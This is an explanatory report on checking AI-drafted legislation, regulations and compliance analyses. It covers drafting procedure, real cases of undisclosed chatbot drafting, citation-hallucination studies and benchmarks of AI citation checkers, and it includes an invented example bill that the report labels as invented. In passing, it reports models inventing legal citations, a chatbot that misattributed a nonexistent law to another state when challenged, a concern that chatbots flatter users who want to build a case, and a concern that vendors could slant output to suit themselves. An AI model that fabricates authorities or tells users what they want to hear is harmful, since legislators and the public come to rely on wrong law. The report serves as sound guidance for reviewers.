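# Verifying AI-drafted legislation, regulations and compliance analyses

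## What there is to check in an AI-drafted legal text

Verifying an AI-drafted legal text means looking for its errors before anyone has to obey it or rely on it. The text may be a bill, a regulation or a compliance analysis. A bill is a proposed statute, which becomes law only if a legislature passes it. A regulation is a rule that a minister or agency makes under a power in a statute. Lawyers outside the United States often call such rules delegated legislation, and they call the provision that authorises them and limits their content the enabling power. A compliance analysis is a report on whether a product, building, company or programme meets the rules that apply to it, such as whether a new block of flats satisfies the fire code. It doesn't make law, but a company that relies on a wrong one may break the law without knowing it.

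Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft any of these in minutes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that US congressional staff already write bills with ChatGPT and Claude, and that congressional lawyers say repairing the drafts takes longer than drafting. ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation has planned to draft regulations with AI. Official use by legislatures was still rare in 2024. In a survey that Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) cites in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 3% of parliaments used AI to draft bills and manage amendments that year, and 27% planned to.

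### The path of a bill

In the United Kingdom, many people work on a government bill before it reaches Parliament. Policy officials in a department write down what they want. The department's lawyers turn this into instructions, which set out the current law and the intended change. Lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the government's drafting office, then write the clauses. At least two of these lawyers usually work on a bill, according to the government's guidance *Legislative process*. They send their drafts to the departmental lawyers, who discuss them with the policy officials and return comments. This continues until both sides are content. A Cabinet committee then considers the near-final text and decides whether ministers may introduce it.

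A language model can write the papers that accompany the bill as easily as it can write the clauses, so these papers need checking too. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) sets out who writes and who receives them. Officials and departmental lawyers prepare explanatory notes, which clerks in both Houses must approve for publication. The department publishes an impact assessment, an official estimate of the law's costs and benefits. A minister signs a statement on the bill's compatibility with the European Convention on Human Rights. The department must also write a delegated powers memorandum justifying every power the bill would give to ministers, with particular attention to Henry VIII powers, which let a minister change statutes by order, without a new statute. The memorandum goes to a House of Lords committee that specialises in delegated powers.

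In Parliament, first reading is a formality and second reading is a debate on principle. Legislators first go through the text line by line at committee stage. In the Commons, the committee usually hears from experts and interest groups before it starts, according to the Cabinet Office. Report stage deals only with amendments. At third reading the Commons can change almost nothing, though the Lords can still tidy the drafting. The second House goes through the same stages, and the bill moves back and forth until both Houses agree on one text. Royal Assent then makes it an Act. Most provisions take effect later, commonly after two months or on a date the government chooses. After three to five years, the department should report to a Commons committee on how the Act has worked.

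A bill in the US Congress can reach a vote with relatively few readers. Members and their staff typically consult the nonpartisan attorneys of their chamber's Legislative Counsel office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). After a Member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee that receives far more bills than it can pursue, and the chair chooses which ones get attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but a bill can advance without one. Committee members work on the wording at the markup, a meeting where they vote on amendments and sometimes replace the entire text. A committee report that explains the provisions and includes a cost estimate often accompanies the bill after that.

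The House considers most of the bills that reach its floor under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, so a drafting error that gets past the committee is unlikely to be corrected there. The Senate can debate and amend bills more freely, but whichever chamber acts second usually accepts the first chamber's exact text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

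### The path of a regulation

US agencies issued 2,441 law-like regulations in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual process. An agency drafts a rule under authority from Congress. If the rule is "significant", the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, reviews its content and any cost-benefit analysis and collects other agencies' views. The agency then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, citing its legal authority. The public typically has at least 30 days to comment.

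After reviewing the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with its responses, and the rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. An agency may skip public comment when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, in which case the public doesn't review the draft before it is issued. Congress can still overturn the rule by joint resolution. A court can set it aside if, for example, the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its statutory authority, but people may already have to follow the rule by then.

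British regulations go through a shorter process. About 75% follow the negative procedure, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. The minister signs the regulation and lays it before Parliament, and it stands unless either House votes it down, usually within 40 days. Around 25% need active approval, in most cases from both Houses. In the Commons, a committee of 16 to 18 members, usually without expertise in the subject, debates most of these for up to 90 minutes, often much less.

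The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments gives regulations their closest legal reading, looking for legal and drafting defects. It checks whether a regulation is technically correct and whether the minister has made it properly under the enabling power, according to the UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*. It leaves policy to a separate Lords committee, which has no Commons equivalent. Parliament hardly ever rejects a regulation. The Commons last voted one down under the negative procedure in 1979 and last refused to approve one under the affirmative procedure in 1978, according to the Institute for Government. Parliament usually cannot amend a regulation either, so a member who spots a mistake on the day of the vote must accept the text with the mistake in it or oppose the whole regulation. This is a good reason to use the joint committee's offer to read drafts before ministers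 lay them.

A compliance analysis goes through no official process, so the firm that ordered it may be its only reader until a regulator, a buyer or a court asks to see it.

### What a check compares the text with

Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so finding nothing odd in a draft is only weak evidence that it is correct. Checking a draft requires comparing it with something else, and the choice of comparison largely determines how certain the result can be.

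| Compared with | An error it could reveal | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| A database of laws and court decisions | A report cites a regulation that no agency ever issued | Definite, if the database is complete |
| The current wording of the law | A bill deletes the word "annual" from a section that does not contain it | Definite, if the wording is up to date |
| A logical rule | One section orders a clinic to keep a record for five years, and another orders it to destroy the same record after two | Definite, once someone has settled what each sentence means |
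| A reader's judgement | A hospital may hire "doctors and nurses with ten years' experience", and it is unclear whether the doctors need the ten years | Competent readers may disagree |
| The events that follow | Officials predict that a lower speed limit will halve road deaths, and deaths stay the same | Arrives only after the law is in force, and other causes may blur it |

One sentence of a draft may need more than one of these comparisons, for example when it cites an authority. An authority here means any statute, regulation or court decision that a writer cites to support a legal statement. A citation hallucination is an AI-produced citation to an authority that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. A reviewer can use a database to establish whether a cited court decision exists, but someone has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the sentence, and two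 lawyers may disagree on a hard point.

Before a computer can prove that two duties conflict, the legal text has to be translated into logic or code, a step called formalisation. If the translation is faulty, the proof can be logically sound but not apply to the law as written. A person therefore has to compare the translation with the original, which takes judgement.

Reviewers have to rely mostly on judgement to check for ambiguities and loopholes. Wording is ambiguous when competent readers can understand it in more than one way, as with the hospital's hiring rule. A loophole is a way to obey the words of a law while defeating its purpose. Suppose a town forbids shops to *sell* fireworks, and a shop starts giving them away with a £20 box of matches. The ban's wording may be clear, its citations correct and its definitions consistent, so the reviewer has to think of the giveaway to find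 the loophole.

A reviewer checking a compliance analysis also needs facts about the thing being assessed that legal databases don't contain, such as the width of a staircase. A report may quote the fire code perfectly and still be wrong because the staircase is 10 centimetres narrower than the plans show.

### Recall and precision

Most checks miss some errors and raise some false alarms, and it takes two numbers to describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of real errors that the check finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that point to real errors. Suppose that a draft contains 10 errors and that a program gives 12 warnings, 8 of which identify a real error, a different one each time. Then

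recall = 8/10 = 80%, and precision = 8/12 ≈ 67%.

The reviewer spends time on four warnings for nothing, and two errors stay in the text.

Precision and recall can each be misleading without the other. If 10 of a draft's 200 sentences each contain one error, a program that flags every sentence has perfect recall but a precision of 5%, and its user still has to read the whole draft. A program that flags one obvious error and nothing else has perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

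Precision also depends on how many errors the draft contains. If the first program checks a cleaner draft with only one error, it might still have an 80% chance of finding an error and still raise four false alarms. On average it would then give 0.8 correct warnings for every 4 false ones, so only about 17% of its warnings would be correct. A vendor's precision figure from tests on very poor drafts may therefore be far too high for an office whose drafts are good.

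Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can calculate precision by checking only the warnings, but calculating recall requires knowing how many errors the text contains, including those that nobody has noticed. Testers can estimate recall by planting known errors in a sound text and counting how many the check finds, but the result applies to real drafts only if the planted errors resemble the ones that language models make.

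### The Rented Scooter Bill

Suppose a government wants fewer rented electric scooters left lying on footways (pavements, or sidewalks in American usage), and an official asks a language model for a short bill. The bill below is invented, as is the Road Vehicles Act it would amend. It belongs to no real country and mixes British and American conventions, with a minister who makes orders and a charge in dollars.

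Section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act currently reads:

> No person may leave a vehicle on a footway unless the vehicle is disabled.

The model produces this:

> **Rented Scooter Bill**
>
> **1.** In section 40(2) of the Road Vehicles Act, strike "vehicle" and insert "vehicle or rented scooter".
>
> **2.** In this Act, "operator" means a person who offers 50 or more scooters for rent.
>
> **3.** An operator must pay a charge of $40 a year for each scooter.
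>
> **4.** A provider must remove a scooter left near a school within two hours.
>
> **5.** An operator must not move a scooter between 8 a.m. and 11 a.m.
>
> **6.** The minister may by order amend any Act to give effect to this Act.

Clause 1 is an amending instruction, a sentence that specifies which words of an existing law to remove, insert or replace. The other clauses are new law and do not amend existing text.

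The model also supplies an explanatory note that cites a nonexistent court case and predicts that the bill will lead to 30% fewer injuries. The clauses have faults too, and most of them are harder to find than the fake citation.

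## Who drafts law with AI, and whether they say so

The official who asked for the Rented Scooter Bill knows which of its contents the government wanted and which the model added, but a reviewer who receives only the text does not. For example, Clause 2 applies to operators with 50 or more scooters. If a minister settled on 50 after talking to small firms, the number is a policy decision and the reviewer should leave it alone, but if the model supplied it, someone still needs to decide what the number should be.

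### A water-meter law in Porto Alegre

Councillors in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people, passed an ordinance in 2023 without knowing that ChatGPT had drafted it. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, wanted to stop the municipal water department from charging residents to replace stolen meters. He picked a boring subject because he expected the ordinance to pass easily, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished.

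A record on the website of Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara de Vereadores, describes how the text was produced. The prompt was a single sentence asking for a municipal bill banning the charge. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, returned eight articles and a statement of reasons. The text went into the council's electronic system unaltered on 7 June 2023. The statement of reasons broke off mid-sentence because the model had reached its length limit. Rosário hadn't noticed, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), but the council's drafting section had. On 21 June his office sent a complete version, also written by ChatGPT. Two days later the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and brought the draft into line with good legislative technique.

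The section had changed the law's content. ChatGPT had written a separate law protecting "the owner of the property". The drafters made it a new article of the city's 1987 law on water services and changed the protected person to "the user of the service", which could matter a good deal to a tenant. They also removed a clause that let the water department make further rules. The statement of reasons in the bill as filed (Rosário, 2023, *Projeto de Lei Complementar*) still opens with a promise to protect owners, but ends with a promise to protect users. The bill carries the councillor's name and doesn't mention ChatGPT.

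| Part of the ordinance | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| No charge for replacing a stolen meter | The prompt |
| Users must report the theft immediately | ChatGPT |
| The department has 30 days to replace the meter, and if it is late it may not charge for the unmetered period | ChatGPT |
| The department may charge users whose proven negligence allowed the theft | ChatGPT |
| Protection for users of the service rather than owners | The drafting section |

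The 36-member council approved the bill unanimously in October. The mayor signed it on 23 November, as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023) records, and Rosário then revealed on social media how he had produced it. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fox News, that if he had said so earlier, the proposal "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". The council's president called it a dangerous precedent but soon changed his mind. No Brazilian law forbade what Rosário had done.

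The same report's description of the ordinance as written entirely by ChatGPT is true only of the draft Rosário submitted, because the council enacted the drafting section's wording. The model had a more lasting influence on the policy. Rosário said he kept the waiver of water charges because he thought it a good idea, "even though it wasn't mine". The exception for negligent users also came from the model, and it could remove much of the ordinance's protection, depending on what security the department expects of a household. The statement of reasons claims that the city often makes owners pay for stolen meters, but the prompt had supplied no evidence of this. The councillors might have accepted all of this even if they had known about the model's role, but they didn't know there was a reason to ask.

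### Declared, partly declared and discovered

Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, had been open about a similar experiment ten months earlier. His office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the prompt and the resulting resolution, which expresses support for Congress focusing on AI. The resolution contains little to check, because it is only 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023), and it cites no authority, amends no law and imposes no duty.

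*An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (Finegold, 2023), a Massachusetts state senator's bill to regulate models like ChatGPT, discloses the use of AI in its title. The final section, which Governing quotes, attributes any errors to the human authors and not to the model. It doesn't identify the provisions that ChatGPT wrote, although Barry Finegold later said the model had got the drafters about 70% of the way.

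Arizona's HB 2394 went further than either because it became binding law. It lets a candidate for public office go to court over a deepfake, a digital impersonation. KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024) reports that the sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, had ChatGPT write the definition of a deepfake and said that several human lawyers reviewed it. The definition is a sensitive part to delegate because it determines which videos the law covers. The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2394* shows that no legislator voted against the bill in either chamber's final vote. Kolodin spoke freely to journalists about using ChatGPT, but a spokesperson for the governor said the governor hadn't known of its part when she signed the bill.

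In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House, accidentally disclosed its use of AI when it filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the summary's first line contained some garbled words, a time stamp and "Claude responded:", which a staffer had copied from Anthropic's chatbot together with the answer. Luna replied that no legislation is ever drafted with AI. In a post quoted by The Advocate (2026), she wrote that bill text comes from the House's Legislative Counsel, which may not use AI. She said her staff had used Claude only for a summary and for spellchecking.

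The general claim is wrong, though Luna may well be right about this amendment. A Republican aide told the Post that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, and the House drafting office already receives AI-written drafts from congressional staff. The office later corrected the summary, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026). The description of Luna's border amendment in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* is now in ordinary official prose that would give a member no reason to suspect Claude was involved.

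The staffer broke no House rule by using a chatbot. Under House guidance, staff may use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise one, and they may not give it sensitive material such as constituents' details. Most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody the paper asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Violations come to light mainly when staff report themselves or a colleague.

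State legislatures often have no policy on AI use. Representative Scott Odenbach of South Dakota has asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for first drafts of bills but couldn't recall which ones (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*). Because he couldn't recall them, nobody can now trace those drafts, even with his full cooperation.

### What governments plan, and who would check

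These were individual legislators, but some governments want to make AI drafting routine. Their plans differ greatly in how much of the text AI would write.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write new laws and propose changes to existing ones, drawing on court rulings and data about how the laws work in practice. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%, but gave much less detail about who would check the drafts.

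The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft regulations with AI, which ProPublica revealed in January 2026, relies on the department's staff to check the drafts. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into Gemini, Google's model. Gemini produced what looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which a US agency sets out a planned rule for public comment. One staffer recalled that it appeared to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee understood the department's vision to be that staff would "proofread this machine product".

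The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini shouldn't need more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. That could leave nearly the whole month for checking, which could be an improvement on a hurried human draft. But Zerzan also said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and was "flooding the zone". If it uses the saved time to produce more rules, each one gets less attention. The department has also lost more than 100 attorneys since President Trump returned to office.

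A staffer told ProPublica in January that the department had used AI on an aviation rule that was still unpublished. Later reports have focused more on the use of AI to analyze public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral.

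In July 2025, Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use AI software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up, in a drive to reduce regulation by a third, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The software scans regulations and guidance for passages to streamline and can propose new wording with supporting citations that officials can check. An agency that accepts a proposal still has to amend the regulation by the state's normal procedure. McQue also named the US Department of Education and a South Carolina campaign group as Vulcan's clients or contacts. In a comment under the article, Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied that the company works with either. He also denied that anyone had contacted the company, whereas McQue reported that it didn't respond. Jones did not dispute the account of Virginia's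 use of the software.

Parliamentary trials have been more cautious. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes three:

- New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI in 2025 on first drafts of clause-by-clause explanatory notes. Over-reliance was one of the concerns that shaped the test.
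- Italy's Chamber of Deputies backs a project called GENAI4LEX-B, which summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.
- Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that classifies legislative material, and giving staff easier access to Claude, Gemini and GPT. It promises strong security and transparency.

In the New Zealand test, the clauses exist before the model starts, so a reviewer can check each note against the clause it explains. A wrong note can still mislead legislators, but it doesn't change what the law requires. In the Italian project, the AI is itself one of the checkers.

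### The case for AI drafts and the case against

Speed matters most to people without help. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, told McQue that the state's legislators have no offices or paid staff. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat, and she used AI summaries to work out where to look.

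Supporters also point out that the human drafts are not very good. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. Legislators have also long copied bills from other states or taken them from lobbyists, and Rosário defended using ChatGPT by saying that councillors copy other cities' laws anyway. The comparison is imperfect because a law copied from another city has usually been in force somewhere, so a reviewer can ask how it worked, while a model can produce a provision that no one has tried.

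Critics worry about errors that look authoritative. John McCullough, who heads the office that reviews every South Dakota bill, asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative question and received a citation to a state law that doesn't exist. When he objected, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, guards against such mistakes by asking Grok a question ten times and trusting an answer that comes back nine times. This catches answers that vary at random, but not a mistake the model makes consistently.

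Other objections would remain even if the models made no factual errors. Calo thinks that models trained on existing laws will pull new ones towards past practice. Priestley notes that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and that legislators usually come to them wanting to build a case. She also worries that when legislators use a model on bills about AI, the company that makes it could shape its output to suit the company's interests. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that models cannot supply policy judgement because they only predict a sensible next word. That mechanism alone doesn't prove his point, since text produced this way may contain a good policy idea, as Rosário thought his did. But if none of a legislature's members noticed a policy choice in a bill, the legislature did not make that choice.

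Much of this disagreement is about whether a competent person will later read the draft with enough time and the power to change it. Calo is fairly relaxed because senior staff and members normally vet a first draft. Priestley describes how that vetting could fail. A lobbyist could generate an amendment and hand it to a committee chair, and the text could pass without any lawyer having read it. She knew of no case where this had happened. It would be difficult in South Dakota, because McCullough's office reviews every proposal before it gets onto the list of bills.

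### Reasoned decision-making

Congress can pass a statute without giving reasons, but a US agency has to show that it reached its rule by reasoned decision-making. Courts derive this duty from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute under which they set aside arbitrary rules.

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerns the Transportation Department, whose road safety agency had dropped a requirement for cars to have automatic seatbelts or airbags. The agency reasoned that manufacturers would choose belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under that judgment, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. Its decision is arbitrary if it ignores an important aspect of the problem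 or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An agency must also answer the significant points in public comments.

An agency explains its reasons for a rule in a long preamble, which courts treat as the main evidence that the agency thought about the matter. At the Transportation Department's demonstration, a staffer recalled, the presenter dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could produce.

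AI drafting could breach the duty in several ways. The model might cite a study that doesn't exist or doesn't support the rule. It might write a smooth justification that ignores an obvious alternative, as the agency did in 1983. It might also supply reasons that weren't the agency's own. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. An official who makes a decision and then asks a model for a rationale runs a similar risk if the record reveals it.

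Sorting comments by sentiment can hide points that an agency has to answer. Suppose a US agency proposed the scooter bill's $40 charge as a rule, and a small operator sent a letter with accounts showing that the charge would force it to close. A tool could correctly file the letter under "opposed", but the agency would still have to answer the point about small operators. Someone would have to read the letter, or at least an accurate summary, to find that point.

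Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, raises a broader concern in Lee's report that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) likewise reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. This opacity seems decisive only where the agency's real reason for a decision is that the AI recommended it. Courts judge an agency's stated reasons against the record and do not examine officials' private thinking either, and an official who has read the evidence and can defend each step may adopt a sentence that Gemini wrote. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that the danger lies in cutting corners, because a judge can strike down a rule if the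 agency skips required procedures.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

A requirement to say "AI helped to write this" would not help a reviewer much. Luna said that most congressional staff use it, and if she is right the label would soon appear on nearly everything. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British body that studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that there should be transparency about "what will be declared when and how". For the Rented Scooter Bill, a useful declaration might read:

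> An official asked a language model for a short bill to reduce the number of rented scooters left on footways. The model chose the threshold of 50 scooters, the $40 charge, the two-hour limit and the hours in clause 5, and it wrote the explanatory note. Nobody has yet looked up the court case or found a source for the 30% figure.

A reviewer with this note would know which numbers to take back to the minister and look up the court case first. The model's name and the date would also help, because models differ in their typical errors. The Porto Alegre council's record covers most of this in a few pages. If councillors had seen it before the vote, they could have debated the negligence exception knowing that ChatGPT had suggested it and that nobody had yet argued for it.

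Rosário objects to disclosure, saying it would have been unfair to residents if a good proposal had failed simply because AI wrote it. He has a point about prejudice, but the argument is awkward for a legislator to make because it lets the sponsor decide what colleagues may consider. A duty to tell the drafting office and the committee, without a label on the bill's cover, would partly address his concern.

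The practical objections to a duty to declare AI use are harder to answer. A rule has to draw a line somewhere between spellchecking and writing whole clauses. Luna described Claude's work as both a summary and a spellcheck, which suggests how people would argue about that line. Enforcement would depend on people being honest and remembering how they used AI, and Odenbach already cannot remember. Reviewers might also relax when a draft arrives without a declaration, but they would still have to give it the same basic checks. The duty therefore makes most sense if it is narrow, covering legal provisions, citations and factual claims that a model supplied, and if the sponsor has to keep the prompt and the first output. Some courts already require lawyers to declare AI use in their filings.

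Software that detects AI-written text can't reliably show which bills were drafted with AI. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. Later products are better, but even a good one is less helpful than it seems. When AI-drafted bills are rare, many of the bills it flags may be human-drafted. When they are common, a bill it doesn't flag may still be quite likely to be AI-drafted. Suppose a legislature receives 200 bills, 180 of them AI-drafted, and a detector flags 90% of the AI-drafted bills and 5% of the others. It flags 162 AI-drafted bills and only one human-drafted bill, but 18 of the 37 bills it doesn't flag, about half, are also AI-drafted.

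Statutes are also hard for AI-text detectors to classify, because they are formulaic and reuse wording from other statutes, and because drafting offices rewrite them. In Porto Alegre, a detector would have been analysing the drafting section's sentences. More importantly, detectors classify wording, but the reviewer needs to know where the ideas came from. If a councillor takes a model's suggestion to waive the water charges and puts it in their own words, a perfect detector will correctly classify the sentence as human-written.

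## Checking that cited authorities exist and support the text

The explanatory note to the Rented Scooter Bill cites a court case that doesn't exist. A reviewer can discover this without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the note. Suppose the sentence reads:

> Operators already answer in law for scooters that their customers abandon (*Marsh v. Fleet Hire*, 212 Road Law Reports 418, 423).

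In the bill's imaginary country, Road Law Reports is a real series of court decisions. The reference points to volume 212, to a decision that starts on page 418, and to a passage on page 423. The reviewer takes six steps:

1. List every citation in the draft, together with the sentence it supports.
2. Look up the reference in a database.
3. Compare the name in the draft with the name in the database.
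4. Find any quotation in the authority, and check the page or section number.
5. Confirm that the authority is still in force.
6. Read the authority and decide whether it supports the sentence.

This order saves work because a citation that fails an early step needs none of the later ones. *Marsh v. Fleet Hire* fails at step 2 because page 418 of volume 212 falls in the middle of a decision about parking fines, and no index lists a case by that name. Deleting the citation would leave the claim in the note, so someone still has to find out what the law is. If operators are legally responsible for abandoned scooters, clause 4 may be unnecessary.

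The same steps work for statutes, with the Act's title and section number in place of the parties and pages. The list in step 1 should cover footnotes, explanatory notes and reference lists as well as the main text.

### Errors that need a lookup and errors that need reading

False citations in US court filings became a well-known problem with *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts them into five types.

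| Type of error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A lookup |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a reference number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup |
| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 for something on page 514 | Opening the decision at that page |
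| Misquotation | A plaintiff put words in quotation marks that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Searching the decision for the words |
| Misrepresentation | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving the exact defamatory words, which the decision doesn't discuss | Reading the decision |

A reviewer can catch a non-existent case or a mismatched name by looking up the citation. To catch a misquotation or a wrong page number, the reviewer needs the full text but can search it instead of reading it. To catch a misrepresentation, where the draft cites a real authority for a point it doesn't support, someone has to understand the decision. Misrepresentation is also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that one public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 933 of which include a misrepresented authority.

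None of the five types covers an authority that a legislature has since repealed or a higher court has since overruled, so test results based on them don't measure step 5. That step matters for AI drafts because a model without search tools can draw only on the law in its training data, which stops at some date. CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions maintained by the nonprofit Free Law Project, does not show whether a decision is still good law. Reviewers usually need a commercial service such as Westlaw or Lexis for that.

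At step 2, a case may be real even if the lookup fails, because the database may be incomplete. CourtListener has no entry for "2006 WL 644442", the Westlaw number for *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real case. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 check this citation, the model searched the web after the failed lookup and found another federal court document that cites the same number.

### How often models get citations wrong

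Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT produces false citations that a lookup can expose. They wrote 92 prompts that might have led to the false citations found in court filings, and gave them to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25% of those from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024 but had risen to 6.57% by GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

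These rates are minimums, because the researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a reviewer is less likely to recognise it.

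The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1, is now a year old. The rate fell and then rose across the eight models, which is a good reason not to assume that current models have solved the problem, but the study didn't measure their rates.

Bills tend to cite statutes more than court cases, so a benchmark from Colombia, where statutes are the main source of law, is closer to what a legislative reviewer faces. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put questions to 15 models that had no search tools, and classified all 5,140 numbered legal norms that the models cited for 350 of the questions. Of these norms, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but wrong for the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. A reviewer who checked only for existence would have caught about one bad citation in 30 (1.6 / (45.2 + 1.6) ≈ 3.4%).

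Accuracy varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B got 23.1%. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, which might have biased its own score, but a legal expert and two students checked a subset of the answers, citation by citation, and agreed with its verdicts on bad citations in 91% of cases. Some of the hardest questions required an exact article number in a recent statute, such as the article that sets out a conciliator's duties. A bill that amends existing law depends on getting such numbers right.

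Models are better at judging a citation than at supplying one. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models without search tools could name the authorities that a US court had relied on, and none scored above 7 out of 100. The scoring gave no credit for a good authority that the court hadn't cited. Scores ranged from about 40 to 96 when models were asked whether a given citation was right.

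Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a variant of Kent Roe's method of asking Grok the same question ten times, and it has a similar weakness. On the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian benchmark, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Demir recounts a study published in 2025 in which Magesh and colleagues found that commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though the tools search a legal database before answering. Some vendors had marketed these tools as hallucination-free. Vendors have had time to improve their products since, so the finding is now mostly a reason to be wary of marketing claims.

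### AI citation checkers

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short texts to test programs that check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were statements generated by language models about what a case had decided, and most were wrong. They ran the programs on 390 of the texts.

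GPT-5 worked as an agent, choosing up to 30 actions per text. It could look up a citation, search within a decision or search the web. It found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without these tools, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

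| Type of error | Recall of GPT-5 | Recall of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Wrong page numbers lower both agents' overall recall. Free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers, so the agents frequently had nothing to check the cited page against. A wrong page is also the least harmful of the five errors, since a reader who has the right decision can find the passage by searching.

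The 100% scores may overstate performance. The researchers made up citations to law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter. A language model is more likely to invent a case in a real series, where a failed lookup could also mean that the database is missing a real case.

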